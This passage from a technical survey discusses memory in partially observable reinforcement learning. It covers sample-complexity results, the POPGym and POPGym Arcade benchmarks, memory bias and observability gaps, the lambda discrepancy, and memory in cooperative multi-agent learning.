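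An agent could close the gap by training in stages. It would collect data with a fixed behaviour policy, train its memory to predict, freeze the memory and then learn Q-values. If the frozen memory has finitely many values and the agent keeps to its behaviour policy, both the convergence theorem and the bound on lost value apply. But the memory has trained only on histories that the behaviour policy produces. If a better policy leads to different histories, the memory's prediction errors on them may be large, and the bound includes those errors in full.

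### How many samples learning takes

A convergence theorem can be true but useless in practice, because it does not bound how long learning takes. Consider a combination lock with 20 steps and two actions per step. Exactly one sequence of 20 actions opens it and earns a reward, and until the end the agent sees the same thing whatever it does. If the agent could see whether it was still on the right path, it would need at most 20 failed attempts, since each failure would reveal one correct action. Without that information, it has to try whole sequences. There are about a million, so it needs about half a million attempts on average.

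The agent's full history is a perfect information state here, and the lock has only about 40 hidden states. Memory doesn't help because the observations carry no information. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of attempts needed grows as $A^H$, so no algorithm can learn every POMDP from a number of samples that is polynomial in its size.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, identify a large class of problems that excludes such locks. These problems are *weakly revealing*, which means that different beliefs must give observation probabilities that differ by at least some margin. This condition is close to the observability that Golowich and colleagues require for fast planning. Liu and colleagues measure the margin by the smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities, which has one column per hidden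 state. This value is the least that the observation probabilities can change for a given change in the belief. For the lock it is 0, because nothing the agent sees depends on whether it is still on the right path.

In this class, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the numbers of hidden states, observations, actions and steps, in the accuracy required and in one over the margin. The algorithm keeps every model of the environment that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. From these, it picks the model that predicts the highest achievable return and follows that model's best policy. This policy is already good unless its real return is lower than predicted, in which case the new data are evidence against the model.

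The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two-state example doesn't satisfy it, but an agent that remembers its last action learns the problem within a few dozen steps. Liu and colleagues also extend the result to problems where single observations reveal too little but sequences of $m$ observations reveal enough, though the number of samples needed grows with $A^m$.

The guarantee bounds the number of samples, not the amount of computation. In each round the algorithm has to search a set of POMDPs and find an optimal policy for them, and planning is PSPACE-complete even for a single known POMDP. The algorithm's memory is the belief state of a learned model, so the result also does not show whether a recurrent network trained by gradient descent would learn as efficiently.

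## How to tell whether a memory is doing its job

The bounds on lost performance depend on how well a memory predicts after every possible history, which nobody can measure for a trained agent on any sizeable task. Researchers compare scores instead. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because adding a memory changes several things about an agent at once, and because an agent can do well in many partially observable tasks without remembering anything.

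### What else moves a score

A memory model adds parameters, which can improve a policy even if the memory holds nothing useful. Matching agents for size is also hard. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses the same inputs, learning algorithm, replay and exploration for every memory it compares, and its GRU has the same width and depth as its transformers. The GRU still has roughly 1.9 million parameters, compared with 3.2 million for the transformers. Memory can also lower a score by making training harder.

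The task may not need memory. Mazes are a popular test, but Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) point out in *POPGym* that an agent can visit every square of a maze without loops by following the wall. Loops can trap a wall-follower, but a policy with a little randomness eventually gets out.

### POPGym

POPGym contains 15 partially observable tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and 13 models to compare on them. In some tasks the agent repeats something it saw earlier, and in others it balances a pole without seeing its position, plays Battleship, counts cards or explores a maze. Morad and colleagues trained every model with PPO, in more than 1,700 runs. A run's score is the best average episode reward it reached, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are nine of the 13 results:

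| Memory | All tasks | Without mazes |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| Independently recurrent network | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| Stacked frames | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Linear transformer | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| None | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| None, but with a clock | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| State space model (S4D) | −0.180 | −0.119 |

The GRU did best overall, although several of the newer models had beaten it and the LSTM by wide margins in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. One of those models, S4D, often crashed in POPGym because its weights exploded. Morad and colleagues could not explain why the results differed from those in supervised learning. They used cautious settings and did not tune each model, so S4D's score is weak evidence about linear recurrent models in general, and later ones have done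 much better.

The results of agents without memory are just as informative. The plain memoryless agent scored highest on almost all the maze tasks, so maze results alone are weak evidence for a memory model. A memoryless agent given a clock nearly solved the easy version of pole balancing, even though the time alone doesn't determine where the pole is. In Battleship, all 13 models ended with nearly the same reward. Memory should help in that game, because an agent that forgets where it has fired will waste shots, and Morad and colleagues suspect that PPO failed to make use of it.

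The paper also repeats the claim that memory restores convergence guarantees, and adds in a footnote that the memory must include past actions. In its Battleship experiment, the trained agent fell far short of what that claim implies.

### The same game with and without the hidden part

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He et al., 2026) separates these causes by giving each of its ten video games a fully observable version and a partially observable one, with the same rules, rewards, actions and image size. In Battleship, the fully observable version shows every past hit and miss, while the partially observable one shows only the result for the square under the cursor. The past observations contain enough information to reconstruct the full view, so the best achievable return is in principle the same in both versions.

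This allows two measurements. Let $J$ be an agent's return:

$$\text{memory bias} = J(\text{memory, full view}) - J(\text{no memory, full view})$$

$$\text{observability gap} = J(\text{memory, full view}) - J(\text{memory, partial view})$$

With a full view there is nothing to remember, so the memory bias captures only side effects such as extra parameters or harder training. The gap is what the agent loses by having to reconstruct the view. Rearranging the two definitions shows what the usual score mixes together:

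$$J(\text{memory, partial view}) = J(\text{no memory, full view}) + \text{bias} - \text{gap}$$

Two recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and MinGRU, had almost the same average return under partial observability, 0.469 and 0.471. Gated DeltaNet was better at recovering the hidden information, with a gap 0.090 smaller, but it was harder to train, with a bias 0.091 more negative, and the two effects cancelled. Averaged over all games, every memory model had a negative bias, although each agent had a direct connection that let its policy bypass the memory.

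The results for individual games show how to read the two numbers. These are for the linear recurrent unit (LRU), with the bias and gap calculated from the published returns:

| Game | No memory, full view | LRU, full view | LRU, partial view | Bias | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, hard | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Navigator, easy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Battleship, hard | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
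| Tetris, easy | −0.23 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.76 | 0.00 |

In pole balancing the memory does its job, since a memoryless agent with the partial view scores only 0.31. In Navigator, where the agent has to remember a map, memory helps a great deal (the memoryless agent scores −0.20) but recovers only part of what the agent loses by having a partial view. In Tetris the gap between the full-view and partial-view scores is zero because the agent fails with either view, so a small gap is a good sign only if the full-view score is also good. In Battleship the agent did better with the partial view, so the gap doesn't measure only lost information. It may also reflect that one view is easier to learn from than the other.

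The measurements can also help in designing the memory. In Battleship and Minesweeper, adding memory layers tended to worsen the bias, while enlarging the memory vector tended to narrow the gap.

### Values that depend on irrelevant history

Wang and colleagues also measured which observations a trained agent's values depend on. For an episode of $n$ steps, they calculated how strongly the final Q-values respond to a small change in each observation $o_t$, then divided by the total:

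$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \bigl\| \nabla_{o_t} Q(z_n, a) \bigr\|_1}{\sum_{i} \sum_a \bigl\| \nabla_{o_i} Q(z_n, a) \bigr\|_1}$$

They call the average of this over many episodes the *recall density*. In a fully observable game, the correct value depends only on the current screen, so all the weight should fall on the last observation. Instead, observations from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share of the weight in every game. Wang and colleagues call this *value smearing*. It also appeared with PPO and DQN. In pole balancing it persisted even with a discount factor of 0, where the agent had to predict only the next reward, so long-delayed rewards can't be the whole explanation.

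An agent state can include irrelevant history and still be Markov. A memory that holds the current screen and some useless facts about the past is still an information state, and a table would learn the right values for it given enough visits to every entry. But a neural network trained on limited data can learn coincidences. If the agent's current policy always reaches good positions through the same opening moves, those moves predict the value as well as the position does. A network that relies on them will estimate the wrong value when the same position follows a different opening.

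Wang and colleagues recorded episodes, added noise to a single past frame and recomputed the agent's later decisions. In pole balancing with an LRU, the noisy frame could still change the chosen action 50 or even 100 steps later. With the full state visible, an exact belief state would have stopped depending on that frame at the next step. Because noise might have confused the image-processing layers, they also shuffled the first few observations of an episode, which leaves each image unchanged. Shuffling changed later decisions too, in a transformer agent as well as in recurrent ones.

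A low recall density doesn't prove that the agent has forgotten something, because the density measures sensitivity to small changes, and a gated network can store a bit reliably while its gradient nearly vanishes. With a partial view, there is also no known correct distribution to compare the density against. Wang and colleagues suggest that smearing may be one cause of negative memory bias, but they haven't shown that it is. Their agents all learned from pixels without a model of the environment.

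### Two value estimates that should agree

Building a fully observable twin requires access to the hidden state. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a test that needs only the agent's own experience. For a fixed policy $\pi$, it compares the Q-values that TD($\lambda$) learns with two different settings of $\lambda$:

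$$\Lambda = \bigl\| Q_\pi^{\lambda_1} - Q_\pi^{\lambda_2} \bigr\|$$

The clearest comparison is between $\lambda = 0$ (one-step bootstrapping) and $\lambda = 1$ (the full return). In an MDP, both converge to the same values, but without the Markov property their values usually differ.

In the two-state example, take an agent that sees only X and plays A 90% of the time. With each hidden state weighted by its long-run frequency, the estimates are:

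| Action at X | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.56 | −6.70 |
| B | −4.96 | −3.66 |

The two columns differ most for B. After a B, the agent usually plays A, which earns +1, and the full return includes that reward. Bootstrapping replaces everything after the first step with the average value of X, −6.4. If the agent remembers its last action, the two columns agree.

If the agent flips a fair coin instead, all four numbers are 0 and the discrepancy disappears, even though X is still not Markov. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy has a non-zero discrepancy, then almost every policy does, so a small random change to the policy will almost surely reveal it.

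In a few environments the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues construct one in which the agent sees two colours in turn, then must go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. Either colour alone gives the agent no information about the right direction, so the expected return from every observation is 0, with or without bootstrapping. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always makes the discrepancy nonzero.

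Minimising the discrepancy can also train a memory. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent PPO agent two value estimates with different values of $\lambda$ and penalised the squared difference between them. In Battleship, a partially observable Pac-Man and two sizes of a rock-sampling task, this agent learned faster and ended with higher returns than ordinary recurrent PPO. On the larger rock-sampling task, the ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for a safe reward of 10 and never improved on it.

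The T-maze suggests why this can help. Suppose the agent ignores its memory and goes up at the junction with probability $q$. Without discounting, the true return is $2q - 1$ after an "up" sign and $1 - 2q$ after a "down" sign, while one-step bootstrapping without memory gives 0 for both. The penalty can therefore train the network to store the sign before the policy has learned to use it, which the reward alone can't do. At $q = 0.5$ the true returns are also 0, so the two estimates agree and the deadlock remains.

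A low discrepancy during training still doesn't prove that the memory is Markov. The theorems apply to estimates that have converged, and the recurrent agent compares state values, which can agree even when Q-values don't. In the two-state example, for instance, both methods give X a value of −6.4.

### Which memories lead in 2026

The answer depends on the task. In their October 2026 study of frozen networks, Wang and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of the GRU and the LRU on four groups of tasks:

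| Test | GRU | LRU | Frozen GRU | Frozen LRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall of one bit | 128 steps | 512 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps |
| POPGym, 18 settings, mean return | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.386 | 0.464 |
| Simulated robots, seven settings, mean return | 842.8 | 831.9 | 772.9 | 791.8 |
| POPGym Arcade, four games, mean return | 0.676 | 0.624 | 0.643 | 0.694 |

The trained LRU does best on long recall, and the trained GRU does best on robot control, where positions or velocities are hidden. The frozen LRU has the highest average in the other two groups of tasks, though its lead over the trained LRU in POPGym is tiny. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers between the recurrent units, the frozen LRU's POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392.

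That study did not include a transformer, but the full POPGym Arcade comparison did. It covered seven memory models, and the LRU had the best overall return. Wang and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they matched the models by the size of their recurrent state, and matching them by parameters or training time could change the order. The transformer did badly on easy Battleship with a partial view, scoring 0.13 against the LRU's 0.67. It was at a disadvantage because, unlike the recurrent models, it could not carry information from one stretch of training data to the next. But it also scored only 0.20 with the full view, where a memoryless agent scored 0.70, so poor memory does not explain most of its low score.

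*CORA* (2026), which presents its own memory, reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that a Transformer-XL agent performs well on the finite tasks in the Memory Gym collection, but that a simple GRU agent beats it on the endless versions. The review also reports that Mamba-2, an input-dependent linear model, is an effective memory and eight times as memory-efficient as the Transformer-XL agent.

Many of these tests mainly reward retaining information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that research has neglected the separate ability to replace outdated information. The tiger agent needs this ability every time it opens a door, though a T-maze agent never does.

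### Conventions between agents

In a cooperative task with several agents, each agent has a partial view and all share one reward. To act well, an agent may have to infer both the state of the environment and what its partners will do. Recurrent agents score highly on many such tasks. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, argue that these agents often succeed by settling on simple conventions rather than by recovering this information in memory.

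In their case study, four agents repeatedly choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours, and the team earns more when the predictions are more accurate. Tessera and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which receive no observations at all. They then replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that follow a fixed cycle of actions:

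| Agent | Score with its training partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do this well because the team can agree on a pattern. If every agent always plays the same action, every prediction is correct without observations. The sighted agents' actions also had little statistical connection to their observations or memory.

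The networks can do more than learn a fixed convention. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two partners whose cycles started at a random point in each episode, so no such convention could work. The recurrent agents learned to identify and predict the cycle, the memoryless agents did worse, and the blind agents failed.

The drop with new partners is therefore a failure to generalise, and it doesn't show that the original agents lacked a Markov state. If a partner always plays the same action, an agent can predict that partner perfectly with an empty memory. The empty memory is an information state for that team, but it stops being one when the team changes. The study also used only one learning algorithm, and its main example is a game where conventions are unusually easy to form.

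In a broader follow-up, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested two algorithms on 37 scenarios. They counted memory as useful if recurrent agents scored significantly higher than memoryless ones and if the recurrent memory helped predict the agent's actions better than the current observation alone. Memory improved the predictions in all 37 scenarios, but recurrent agents scored significantly higher in only 16 of them. An agent's actions can therefore depend on its memory even when the memory doesn't improve its score.

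Five of the 21 scenarios without a gain come from the original version of the cooking game Overcooked, which is fully observable, so memory couldn't help there. In the card game Hanabi, recurrent and memoryless agents scored equally. The 2025 paper took this as a sign that the task doesn't test memory properly, whereas the follow-up says that the algorithms failed to use their memory well. Comparing scores can't show which explanation is right.

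### Choosing a memory

The easiest first step is to train a memoryless agent, both with and without the time step as an input. If a simulator can reveal the full state, the performance of an agent that sees it can serve as a target. If the memoryless agent comes close to that target, adding memory will help little. If the agent that sees the full state also fails, a different memory is unlikely to help, and the problem is probably exploration, the learning algorithm or the size of the network.

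If there is a gap to close, the choice of memory depends mainly on how far back the missing information lies. A window of recent observations, which should normally include actions too, suits tasks where this distance is short and known. In the Arcade version of Breakout, for example, the ball disappears from view for a limited time. Trying longer and longer windows is less reliable when the distance is unknown, as in the T-maze.

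When the agent may have to remember something for an unknown or unlimited number of steps, a GRU or an LRU is the best-supported starting point. The LRU works better for delays of several hundred steps and trains in parallel over time. Comparing the trained memory with a frozen copy shows how much of the score depends on training it.

A transformer makes most sense when the agent has to retrieve particular details from long ago and the whole episode fits in its context. Training it first on the fully observable version of the task is useful because a poor score there points to a training problem that a longer context won't fix. Whichever memory scores best, its score on familiar episodes is weak evidence of how well it handles a faulty sensor. A quick test is to corrupt one early observation and check whether the agent's decisions recover.
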